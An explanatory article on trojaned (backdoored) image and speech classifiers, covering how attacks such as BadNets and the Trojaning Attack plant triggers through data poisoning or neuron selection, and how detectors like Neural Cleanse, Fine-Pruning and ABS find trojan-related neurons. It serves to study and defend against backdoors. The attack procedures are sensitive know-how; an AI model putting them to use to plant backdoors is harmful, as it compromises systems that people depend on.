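# Trojan-related neurons and the detectors that examine hidden layers in infected neural networks

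## What is a trojaned network, and what can a detector examine?

A trojaned neural network works normally until its input contains a secret pattern, the trigger, and then gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. The planted behaviour is called a trojan or backdoor, and the literature usually treats the two words as interchangeable (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020, *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*). As a standard example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a classifier of American street signs that recognised ordinary stop signs but reported a speed limit when a stop sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. An infected network (one that contains a trojan) passes ordinary tests about as well as a clean one because the owner's test images do not contain the trigger.

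Since 2017, researchers have reported that certain neurons in infected networks respond strongly to the trigger. Tang and colleagues observed that existing detectors "usually do not explore" these neurons, though looking for them would seem an obvious way to find a trojan. Whether that observation was accurate and important depends on what a detector is designed to determine and on what counts as exploring a neuron.

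### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network computes its output in layers. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values and the output is one probability for each label. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers and consist of neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation.

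A very common choice for that function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. If it receives 3 and 1, its sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and its activation is 4. If it receives 1 and 3, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. A neuron can therefore stay at zero for most inputs and become active only for a few, which allows it to respond to a trigger and little else. Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels.

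Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small region of the previous layer. Neurons that apply the same set of weights, called a filter, at different positions form a channel. If a filter responds to vertical edges, its channel is a map of where those edges are. Papers on trojans often treat the whole channel as the unit of interest. An input's hidden representation is the vector of all the activations it produces in a hidden layer.

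The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Whatever a trojan does in the hidden layers, it must make the logit of the attacker's target label the highest. A trojan-related neuron is a hidden neuron or channel that responds strongly to the trigger or helps raise the target label's logit above the others. A neuron may respond to the trigger without influencing the output.

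### How a trojan gets in

Attackers most often poison the training data. In Gu and colleagues' procedure, the attacker stamps the trigger on a fraction of the training images, changes their labels to the target label, and trains the network as usual. The network learns its normal task from the unstamped images and learns from the stamped ones to output the target label when the trigger is present. Researchers report accuracy on clean inputs alongside the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) repeated the attack on four image tasks, poisoning 10 to 20 percent of the training images with a white square that covered about 1 percent of the picture. The attack success rate was at least 97 percent on every task, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.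 Retraining a network for a new purpose does not necessarily remove the trojan. When Gu and colleagues retrained their American sign classifier on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25 percent on average.

An attacker can also start from a trained network. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the attacker has downloaded a public model but has none of its training data. The attacker computes a trigger that excites chosen hidden neurons, and creates substitute training images by adjusting pixels until the network assigns each one a given label with high confidence. The attacker then pairs each image, under its own label, with a copy that is stamped with the trigger and given the target label, and retrains the later layers on these pairs. The attack takes minutes to hours and changes the network's weights but not its structure.

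Tang and colleagues add a module to the network and leave its existing weights unchanged. The module has 32 neurons in its hidden layers, receives a patch of four by four pixels, and outputs all zeros unless the patch contains one of its trigger patterns. A merging layer combines the outputs of the module and the original network, giving more than half the weight to the module, so the original network decides on ordinary inputs and the module overrides it when a trigger appears. Gu and colleagues had considered a similar design but rejected it because the customer usually specifies the network's structure, so the attacker has to hide the trigger recogniser among the existing weights. This difference matters for finding trojan-related neurons because an added module has its own neurons, whereas poisoned training can leave trojan and normal functions entangled in the same ones. Jin, Wen and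 colleagues (2024) also list software libraries and hardware as routes of attack in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*.

A trojan attack is different from an adversarial example, which is a small change that fools a network nobody has tampered with and is normally computed for one particular image.

### Detecting an infected network, detecting a triggered input, and repair

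Papers use the words "detection" and "defence" for three different jobs. One is model-level detection, which decides whether a given network is infected. The defender has the network but usually not its training data, as is common for an organisation that buys or downloads a model. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, built its TrojAI programme around this case. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the search for poisoned data was outside the programme's scope. Some model-level methods need the weights and a set of clean, correctly labelled samples. Others examine only the weights and run no inputs, though according to Reese and colleagues these work best on smaller models and with a reference set of other networks for comparison. A defender who can only query the network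 and read its outputs has the least information.

Sample-level detection checks whether a particular training example or incoming input carries a trigger. To screen training data, a defender needs access to that data, including the poisoned part. The best-known method, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), groups training examples by their hidden representations, and the poisoned ones should form a separate cluster. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes that such methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. To screen incoming inputs, a defender needs the running network, or at least the ability to query it, and usually some clean inputs to set the alarm threshold.

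Repair means weakening or removing the trojan. It requires permission to change the network. In practice it also requires clean samples, to check that the change has not ruined normal performance or to restore that performance by further training. NIST lists pruning (deleting neurons or connections), retraining and fine-tuning as repair methods. Reese and colleagues regard removing a trojan completely without damaging normal performance as an unsolved problem.

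These tasks are easily grouped together. Reese and colleagues, for example, discuss rejecting suspicious inputs alongside correcting models in their chapter on mitigation. But success at one task is weak evidence about another. A filter that catches every triggered input still leaves the trojan in the network, and a pruning method may lower the attack success rate without establishing whether the network was infected.

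### Trigger reconstruction in Neural Cleanse

Many model-level detectors try to recover the trigger from the network, which Reese and colleagues judged arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds. Most later work builds on or disputes one such method, Neural Cleanse. It compares how much images of every other class must be changed before the network assigns them a given label. In a clean network, the change needed for a label such as "speed limit" is substantial. If a trojan targets that label, a change no larger than the trigger is enough, whatever the image shows, so the target label should require an unusually small change.

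To measure the cost, Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger by two arrays. The pattern Δ holds colours. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original there. Applied to an image x, they give

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

so that a pixel with mask value 0 stays as it was and a pixel with mask value 1 takes the pattern's colour. For a label y the method then searches for the m and Δ that minimise, over a set of clean images,

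ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the network, ℓ is the loss for failing to output y, and |m| is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels changed. Lowering the first term makes the trigger more effective, and lowering the second makes it smaller. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99 percent of the clean images to y. The search uses gradient descent. It computes how a slight change in each mask and pattern value would alter the total, changes all the values to lower the total, and repeats. The search runs once for every label, and each run yields one mask size.

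The last step is to decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier distinguishes seven signs and the search returns these invented mask sizes.

| Label | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 84 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Yield | 70 | 5 | 0.37 |
| No entry | 91 | 16 | 1.20 |
| Speed limit | 15 | 60 | 4.50 |
| Keep right | 62 | 13 | 0.97 |
| Roundabout | 80 | 5 | 0.37 |
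| Pedestrians | 75 | 0 | 0.00 |

The median mask size is 75. The distances from it are 0, 5, 5, 9, 13, 16 and 60, and their median, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 9. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 13.34, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is its distance divided by that figure, so the index for "speed limit" is 60 / 13.34 = 4.50. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so this network counts as infected, with "speed limit" as the target. The label would stand out less with the ordinary mean and standard deviation, because the one tiny mask pulls the mean down to 68 and inflates the standard deviation to 23, putting "speed limit" only 2.3 standard deviations from the mean.

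Wang and colleagues tested six infected networks, four trained on poisoned data and two that Liu and colleagues had trojaned. All six scored above 3, while their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method had more trouble identifying the target label than detecting that a network was infected. In a face classifier with 1,283 labels, it flagged the true target but also 23 uninfected labels. Some false positives are expected with so many labels, since about 29 would fall that far below the median by chance under a normal distribution, but none did in the clean version of this classifier.

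The reconstructed trigger does not have to look like the attacker's. In the poisoned networks, it appeared in the right place but was somewhat smaller. In one of the networks from Liu and colleagues, the reconstructed trigger worked even though it was in a different part of the image and its mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original.

The method can fail because it assumes that exactly one label has an unusually small mask. If the attacker in the example had used a larger trigger and the mask for "speed limit" had come out at 50, the index would be 1.87 and the network would pass. Wang and colleagues saw this happen with traffic signs once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. Infecting many labels has a similar effect, because small masks are then no longer outliers. With more than 8 of 43 labels infected, the outlier test worked poorly, even though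 the search still recovered the triggers. The basic method also assumes that one trigger works on every image, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, report that reconstruction works poorly when the trigger varies from input to input. False alarms are also possible. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. For the label "airplane" in one common set of small images, it produced a trigger that looked like an airplane.

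### None, implicit and explicit use of hidden neurons

Neural Cleanse shows why "examining hidden neurons" needs a sharper meaning. Detectors can use those neurons in three grades.

At the lowest grade, a detector makes no use of the hidden layers. The defender only sends inputs and reads outputs. Abbasi and colleagues describe methods of this kind, which corrupt an incoming image in several ways and check whether the predictions stay consistent.

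A detector uses hidden layers implicitly when it computes gradients. To find out how changing one pixel would alter the loss, a program has to work backwards from the output through every hidden layer, using its weights and activations. The defender therefore needs the weights, and hidden neurons affect the result, but no step examines what any particular neuron did. The detector in Neural Cleanse works this way and compares mask sizes, which are properties of the input.

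A method uses hidden activations explicitly if it measures them, alters them, or compares them between inputs or networks. Activation clustering is explicit. Methods that use only weight statistics fit the scheme poorly because they examine the hidden layers but compute no activations.

A single paper can combine methods of different grades, just as it can address several tasks. Once the implicit detector has flagged a label, Wang and colleagues pick out the neurons in the second-to-last layer that react most to the reconstructed trigger. They use these neurons explicitly, both for sample-level detection, by rejecting inputs that activate them too strongly, and for repair, by setting their outputs to zero. Their other repair method, which is not explicit, fine-tunes the network on images that carry the reconstructed trigger and the correct labels. This reduced the attack success rate to 6.7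 percent or less in all six networks, whereas fine-tuning on clean images alone left it above 93 percent in the four with poisoned training data.

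## What did the first studies find about trojan-related neurons?

In 2017, two years before Wang and colleagues identified trojan-related neurons, Gu and colleagues looked inside two of their own infected networks to find which parts recognized the trigger.

### Filters and channels in BadNets

One of the networks was a small classifier of handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and two fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. The network classified a digit with the trigger as the next digit up, so a 3 became a 4. Gu and colleagues displayed the weights of the first-layer filters as images and found some filters that appeared to recognise only the trigger.

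This evidence is about weights. For the digit network, they did not report how strongly the channels responded to triggered images or what happened to the trojan when these filters were removed. The filters could not have produced the wrong answer alone, because it depended on both the digit and the trigger, which later layers had to combine.

The other network detected American traffic signs in photographs and sorted them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Its first layer contained no such filters. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the signs and the stickers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may learn to recognise the trigger over several layers. They therefore examined the last of the five convolutional layers, which has 256 channels, in a network that had learned to give a random wrong class to any sign with a yellow square on it. They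 calculated the difference between the layer's average activations on clean images and on triggered images. Three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not change the activations of any others.

A difference in averages does not show that the neurons matter to the output. Gu and colleagues tested whether they do in the network they had retrained on Swedish signs. The retraining replaced only the fully connected layers and left the convolutional layers unchanged, so the same neurons responded to the trigger. Before retraining, they multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by a factor k to make the neurons respond more strongly. The last column below is the difference between the two accuracies.

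| Factor k | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on triggered signs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Stronger neurons made the trigger more harmful, which is good evidence that they influence the output. (The 25 percent drop on Swedish signs that the paper advertises seems to belong to the version with k = 20. A clean network got 70.2 percent of the same triggered signs right, against 45.1 percent here. Without strengthening the damage was considerably smaller.)

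Accuracy on clean signs also fell, by 15.5 points over the whole range. If the neurons had nothing to do with clean images, one would expect little or no loss. One possible explanation is that increasing the weights pushed inactive neurons above the ReLU threshold. For example, if a clean image contributes 0.5 to a neuron's sum and the bias is −1, the total is −0.5 and the neuron outputs zero. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 without changing the bias raises the total to 5 − 1 = 4, so the neuron becomes active. The neurons may also have been weakly active on some clean images from the start, which an average over many images can hide.

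### Pruning the quiet channels

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used the observation to develop a method of repair. Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had also worked on *BadNets*, so the replication came from largely the same group. *Fine-Pruning*'s first author, Kang Liu, is not the Yingqi Liu who led *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*.

The study used three infected networks. A face classifier for 1,283 people identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech classifier classified each spoken digit as the next one up when a certain noise accompanied it. The third was the American traffic-sign detector, again with a trigger that led to an arbitrary wrong class. That attack has no target label, so Kang Liu and colleagues measured its success as the fraction of clean accuracy that the trigger removes. A success rate of 99.2 percent on a network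 with 85 percent accuracy means that fewer than 1 in 100 triggered signs still received the right class.

They call a neuron dormant when it outputs zero. Their plots of average activations in the last convolutional layer of the face network show channels that are dormant on clean faces and active on faces with the sunglasses. They report the same finding for speech. They interpret this to mean that a network has spare capacity that its normal task does not use, and that the trojan occupies some of it.

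If so, a defender can try to remove the trojan without knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, measures accuracy on clean images after each deletion, and stops once accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.

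Kang Liu and colleagues describe three rough phases as channels are deleted. In a layer of ten channels in the face network, for example, five might hardly respond to anything, two might respond to the sunglasses, and three might help tell faces apart. Deleting the five idle channels would change nothing. Deleting the two sunglasses channels would then disable the trojan without changing clean accuracy. Further deletions would damage face recognition, so the defender would stop.

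In this invented layer, the trojan fails once 70 percent of the channels are removed. In the real networks, it failed at between 68 and 82 percent. Most of those channels may have been idle, so this range does not measure the share of the layer that carries the trojan. A ranking by clean activation cannot separate idle channels from trojan channels if both average exactly zero. Since the idle channels tended to be removed first and attack success then fell sharply, the trojan channels probably had small but non-zero averages on clean inputs.

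The trojan failed while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender cannot tell when this happens without the trigger, so Kang Liu and colleagues kept pruning until clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4 percent. By then, attack success had fallen from 99 to 0 percent for faces, from 77 to 13 percent for speech, and from 98 to 35 percent for traffic signs. The 35 percent figure is high partly because any wrong class counts as a successful attack.

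Clean and trojan behaviour can share the same neurons, and Kang Liu and colleagues built an attack that makes them do so. To counter it, they followed the pruning with fine-tuning on clean data. Pruning should remove the dormant trojan neurons, which fine-tuning cannot change because a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every clean input receives no gradient. Fine-tuning can then change the shared neurons that pruning misses, because clean inputs activate them. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The starting values for the ordinary attack differ by about one percentage point from those in the pruning experiment.

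| Network | Ordinary attack: no defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning | Shared-neuron attack: no defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

The combination lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and raised it on traffic signs. As a repair method, it worked well on the two tasks with specified wrong answers but only moderately well on the third.

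Fine-tuning alone left the ordinary attack on traffic signs nearly intact, as the dormancy account predicts. Contrary to that account, it eliminated the trojan in the face network, even though this is the network whose dormant channels appear in the paper's plots. Either fine-tuning altered other weights on which the trojan depended, or the sunglasses channels were active on enough clean faces to receive some gradient. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct. Kang Liu and colleagues also caution that all their networks were convolutional and used ReLU, so the method might not work on other designs.

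### Neurons chosen by the attacker

In both of these studies, training decided which neurons would respond to the trigger. Yingqi Liu and colleagues let the attacker decide. Since their attack computes its trigger to suit a chosen neuron, it needs one that is easy to excite. They score each neuron t in a layer by the total size of its incoming weights,

score(t) = Σⱼ |W(j, t)|

where W(j, t) is the weight from neuron j in the previous layer, and take the neuron with the highest score. The attack then adjusts the pixels inside the trigger's outline by gradient descent until the neuron's activation is as near as possible to a high target value. Retraining strengthens the path from the neuron to the target label and weakens other connections to that label, so that ordinary images do not end up there too.

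The choice of neuron made a large difference in a face classifier with 38 layers. The computed trigger raised the activation of the well-connected neuron with the best score from 0 to 107, but the same procedure left a randomly chosen neuron at 0. After retraining, the trigger worked on 91.6 percent of the original face images with the well-connected neuron and 47.4 percent with the random one. Clean accuracy was 71.7 percent and 57.3 percent, respectively. A trigger computed to excite the output neuron for the target label directly worked on 18.7 percent of the original images, while one aimed at a neuron in a hidden layer worked on 100 percent.

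Using more neurons did not help. The attack succeeded on 86.8 percent of the original faces with one selected neuron, 81.3 percent with two, and 53.4 percent with every neuron in the layer. Clean accuracy was also lower with the whole layer than with one neuron, at 62.2 percent compared with 71.7. In a smaller speech network, the number of neurons hardly mattered, and the attack succeeded every time. Concentrating a trojan in a few neurons can therefore make an attack more effective, at least in a large network. These results do not show whether poisoned training also concentrates a trojan when the attacker does not select neurons.

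Yingqi Liu and colleagues abandoned an early version of their attack, and its results might seem to contradict *BadNets*. They had hoped to use an arbitrary trigger, such as a company logo. They stamped it on training images, looked for neurons whose activation changed by more than a threshold on most of the images, and increased the weights from those neurons to the labels. The resulting face classifier reached only 65 percent on clean images and 64 percent on stamped ones. They explain that often no particular neurons were much more relevant to the trigger than others, since many responded a little and none had a strong effect.

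But they were searching a network that had not yet learned the trojan, whereas Gu and colleagues examined one that had. The two findings are consistent if an unfamiliar sticker weakly affects neurons throughout a clean network and training on poisoned data then creates the specialised neurons. Neither study tracked the same neurons through training to check this.

Dormancy has no special role in this attack. Retraining changes only the layers after the selected neuron. The neuron's incoming weights stay the same, so it still detects whatever facial feature it detected before the attack. A defender who deleted the neuron would remove that feature along with the trojan.

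Wang and colleagues tested their activation-based input filter on both kinds of network, with its threshold set so that 5 percent of clean inputs caused false alarms. The filter missed less than 1.63 percent of triggered inputs in the four networks with poisoned training data, but 4.3 and 28.5 percent in the two that Yingqi Liu and colleagues had trojaned. This is probably because the reconstructed trigger and the attacker's real one excite the neurons differently in those two networks. The filter checks only the neurons identified using the reconstructed trigger, so its misses reflect errors in the reconstruction as well as any weakness in the neurons' response.

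Wang and colleagues prune the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, whereas *Fine-Pruning* prunes those least active on clean images. Wang and colleagues' method can in principle remove a trojan neuron that is also active on clean inputs, but it depends on the reconstructed trigger producing activations inside the network that are similar enough to those of the real trigger.

### The cost of silencing trojan-related neurons

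The sources disagree about how much silencing these neurons harms normal performance. Tang and colleagues write that it "can dramatically harm" performance on the original task, and conclude that existing attacks leave trojan and normal neurons entangled. This was part of their case for putting the trojan in a separate module. But *Fine-Pruning* disabled a face trojan with little loss of normal performance.

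Tang and colleagues cite the 2017 version of the attack by Yingqi Liu and colleagues for their claim. The paper published in 2018 contains no experiment that silences neurons. Its closest result is that clean accuracy falls when the attacker uses a whole layer for the trojan, which is an effect of planting a trojan, not of removing one. Entanglement is still a reasonable guess because the selected neuron keeps its old feature. But this reasoning relies on the design of the attack, and silencing one neuron in a whole layer might barely reduce clean accuracy.

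Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that pruning can harm a model's performance. When they applied *Fine-Pruning* to a classifier of 43 German traffic signs, they found that it "drops model performance rapidly". This does not establish that the trojan's neurons helped to classify the signs. *Fine-Pruning* deletes the channels with the lowest average activity first, and a channel's average can be low because it responds to a rare kind of sign. If the trojan's channels were more active on average, the defender would have deleted useful channels before reaching them, and the loss would come from the order of deletion.

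The number of labels does not explain the difference. The detector in *Fine-Pruning* distinguished only three kinds of sign, and a harder task might leave fewer spare channels, but pruning worked well on the face network, which had 1,283 labels. The size of the pruned layer relative to the task could still matter, but testing this would require varying one factor at a time.

Later work tends to suggest that removing trojan-related neurons does little harm to a network's normal performance. *Preactivation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022) cites several earlier papers for the view that pruning these neurons greatly weakens a trojan "while retaining the model performance", and adds that finding the right neurons precisely is still difficult. Judging by the early evidence, that difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. Pruning poorly chosen neurons harms normal performance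 whether or not the trojan has neurons of its own. Even a perfect selection would do harm if the trojan's neurons also served the normal task, and Kang Liu and colleagues had shown that an attacker can arrange this.

### Response, silence and cause

Saying that a network has trojan neurons can mean that some neurons respond to the trigger, that they are inactive without it, or that they cause the wrong output. The early studies support some of these claims better than others.

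The best-supported finding is that trojan-related neurons respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues and Kang Liu and colleagues found this response in averages over many images. Wang and colleagues tested it more strictly with a filter that has to separate individual inputs, and the filter worked in the networks trained on poisoned data. Yingqi Liu and colleagues produced the response by design, so their result doesn't show what training does by itself.

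The evidence that trojan-related neurons are silent on clean inputs comes mainly from activation plots for one traffic-sign network and one face network. Both cases have complications, because strengthening reduced clean accuracy and fine-tuning removed the face trojan. It is safer to describe the neurons as "much quieter on clean inputs" than as "silent". This matters because a method that searches for dormant neurons will miss a trojan whose neurons also process clean inputs.

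Showing that neurons cause a trojan's behavior requires changing them. Gu and colleagues strengthened the neurons that respond to the trigger, which made the trigger more damaging, but they then retrained the later layers, so part of the effect may come from how those layers adapted. Kang Liu and colleagues removed channels until the trojan failed, which shows that it depended on at least some of them. By then they had removed more than two thirds of the layer's channels, so the result doesn't show which ones mattered. Yingqi Liu and colleagues strengthened the path from a known neuron to the target label and produced a working trojan, but they had designed it around that neuron. A more specific test would be to raise a single neuron's activation on a clean image and check whether the output switches to one particular label.

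## Can stimulating single neurons reveal a trojan?

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) is a model-level detector that changes the activation of one hidden neuron at a time on clean images and checks whether the network's predictions switch to one particular label. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) named it in *ABS* after electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique that applies a current to selected neurons in a living brain and observes the response. The lead author, Yingqi Liu, had also led *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. The defender needs the network's weights and at least one clean image per label, but not the training data or an example of the trigger.

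### Two observations about infected networks

Poisoned training data often contain pairs of images that differ only in the trigger and the label. Liu, Lee and colleagues reason that training will turn the trigger into a strong feature of the target label, and that one or a few hidden neurons will represent this feature. They call these neurons compromised. When a compromised neuron's activation falls within a certain range, the network outputs the target label.

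They also observe that a trojan changes the shape of the region of inputs that a network assigns to the target label. Pictures of airplanes resemble one another, so the inputs that a clean network labels "airplane" should form local regions in the input space. If a trojan targets that label, any picture with the trigger is labeled "airplane", so the region has to cut across the whole space. In a plot against the activations of two neurons, an ordinary label's logit looks like a hill. The target label's logit has a sharp ridge at one value of the compromised neuron, extending over every value of the other. A defender who starts from any clean image and varies the compromised neuron must cross the ridge, so one image per label should be enough.

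Both observations are assumptions about how training usually turns out, and Liu, Lee and colleagues describe the method as heuristic. They also assume that each target label has only one trigger and that the trigger works on images of every class.

### The neuron stimulation function

For a given neuron and image, ABS fixes every other activation in the neuron's layer at the value the image produced. The logit of label i then depends only on the neuron's activation a. The neuron stimulation function Zᵢ(a) describes this dependence, and each combination of neuron, label and image has its own function.

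As an invented example, take a network in which the logit of label A stays at 1.0 whatever the neuron does, while the logit of label C is

Z(a) = 0.1 + 0.06 · max(0, a − 50)

| Activation a | Logit of A | Logit of C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (clean image) | 1.0 | 0.1 | A |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.1 | A |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.7 | A |
| 65 | 1.0 | 1.0 | tie |
| 70 | 1.0 | 1.3 | C |

The clean image gives the neuron an activation of 20, and the network outputs A. The output changes to C once the activation passes 65. If the attacker's trigger raises the activation to 70, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can reproduce the trojan's effect by setting the activation to 70.

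The function for C is flat up to 50 and then rises in a straight line, a bend that comes from a ReLU in a later layer. Here, one neuron in the next layer could have a weight of 1 on *a* and a bias of −50, so that it outputs zero until *a* reaches 50 and *a* − 50 after that. The logit of C is 0.06 times this output plus 0.1. In a deeper network, each neuron adds up several functions made of straight segments, and the sum is also made of straight segments. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, which can add a bend to each segment. The stimulation function is therefore continuous and made of straight segments, however many layers follow.

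A program could therefore compute the function exactly by finding all the bends, layer by layer, but there can be too many to find quickly. If each layer has N neurons, the first layer after the stimulated one can create up to N bends. The next layer can add up to N more to each resulting segment, so k layers can produce on the order of Nᵏ bends, or ten billion for five layers of 100 neurons. Real networks have far fewer bends than this worst case, but the exact method still took hours on complex networks.

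ABS estimates the function by sampling instead. It sets the neuron to a series of values, runs only the later layers, and records the logits. It starts from the value the clean image produced and moves outward in both directions until the slopes stop changing. Where three neighbouring samples do not lie on a line, it adds more between them. In the example, samples at 40, 55 and 70 give logits of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.3 for label C, so ABS would add samples there and find the bend. It can still miss a narrow peak if the samples around it happen to line up. To reduce this risk, ABS staggers the sample points of different labels, so that a bend missing from one label's samples may show up in another's.

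In convolutional layers, the released code sets a whole channel to one value instead of stimulating a single neuron, as Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues point out in *AGNES* (2023). They object that a real image would never make all the neurons in a channel so active at once, so the stimulation may exaggerate the channel's influence.

### From candidate neurons to a reconstructed trigger

To rank the neurons, ABS measures how much each one can raise each label's logit above its value on the clean image. For each label, it takes the smallest increase over the images of all other classes, since a trojan has to work on all of them. It then subtracts the second-largest of these increases from the largest. The following numbers are invented.

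| Neuron | Lift of C on two images | Smallest lift of C | Smallest lift of next label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 and 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 and 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neuron 1 is the best candidate. Neuron 2 lifts C more, but it lifts another label almost as much, so it probably represents a feature that the two classes share. Neuron 3 has a strong effect on only one of the images. In their experiments, Liu, Lee and colleagues kept the ten neurons with the largest gaps in each network.

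A neuron with a large gap may still be clean, because stimulation can set its activation to a value that no input would produce. In one infected digit classifier, a clean neuron and a compromised neuron had similar stimulation functions. But the clean neuron's activation never rose above 1.8 across all the inputs, and at that level it had no effect on the output. An image with the trigger raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

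ABS therefore checks whether a patch on the image can do what the stimulation did. It describes the patch by a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, and searches by gradient descent for the ones that minimise

w₁ · D − w₂ · a + w₃ · |m|

Here a is the candidate's activation, D is the change in the other neurons of its layer, |m| is the size of the mask, and the three weights w balance these terms. A heavy penalty applies if the mask exceeds a preset limit. In a clean network, the same part of an image usually influences many neurons, so raising one neuron's activation also changes the others. Liu, Lee and colleagues expect a compromised neuron to be more independent, because the trigger has to work whatever else the image contains.

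The search uses 30 percent of the available images, and ABS stamps the finished patch on the others. The reconstruction score is the percentage of these stamped images that the network assigns to the suspected label. ABS reports a trojan if a candidate's score stands out from the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons. For the TrojAI competition, Yingqi Liu later changed the search to also reward a higher logit for the target label. He wrote in his notes on the code that more clean images make the results more stable.

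The same procedure can find some triggers that are not patches, such as an Instagram filter, which changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the image. For these triggers, ABS searches for a simple transformation, favoring those that keep the image similar to the original. Liu, Lee and colleagues limited this search to filters that a single layer of computation can imitate.

### Results on infected and clean networks

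They tested ABS on 177 infected and 144 clean networks, covering seven network designs and six data sets. They trained 170 of the infected networks themselves, using seven pixel triggers and two photo-filter triggers, and took the other seven networks from earlier studies. For most triggers, they poisoned 1, 9 or 50 percent of the training data. ABS received one clean image per label and tried ten candidate neurons per network. Where a row covers several network designs, the clean column gives the range of the designs' highest scores.

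| Task | Highest score in clean networks (%) | Scores in infected networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 60–80 | 90–100 |
| German traffic signs | 33–65 | 93–100 |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 20 | 90–100 |
| Faces | 10 | 100 |
| Age groups | 38 | 100 |
| Detecting American traffic signs | 5 | 77–98 |

Infected and clean networks differ clearly on every task, though the margin is narrow on CIFAR-10. That task uses one image per label, or ten in total, so a difference of ten percentage points may reflect a single image. In one group of 20 clean networks, two reached 80 percent and most stayed below 65. Liu, Lee and colleagues report these scores instead of the final verdicts because the verdicts depend on adjustable settings. They therefore do not report how often the complete detector would raise a false alarm.

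On average, 2 to 8 of the ten candidates counted as compromised, depending on the type of network, because their scores were within 5 percentage points of the best. The true number may be higher, since ABS examined only ten. A patch built from any one compromised neuron worked, and patches built from all of them together looked no better. A defender therefore had to find only one of the several neurons involved in these trojans.

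ABS also scanned 30 networks from an unvetted public collection. Half estimated a person's age group and half estimated gender. In one age network, a reconstructed patch moved 88 percent of 1,000 test images to the group 25–32, while the next-highest rate among the age networks was 57 percent. Liu, Lee and colleagues call this network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". One gender network reached 86 percent, but it stands out less because other gender networks reached as high as 83 percent. Neither result confirms a trojan, because there is no record of how these networks were trained.

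### Comparison with Neural Cleanse

Liu, Lee and colleagues report detection rates for ABS and Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 and German traffic-sign networks that they had trained. For pixel triggers, ABS reached 98 to 100 percent, while Neural Cleanse reached 7 to 33 percent with one image per label and 60 to 78 percent with the whole training set. For photo-filter triggers, ABS reached at least 97 percent and Neural Cleanse at most 33 percent.

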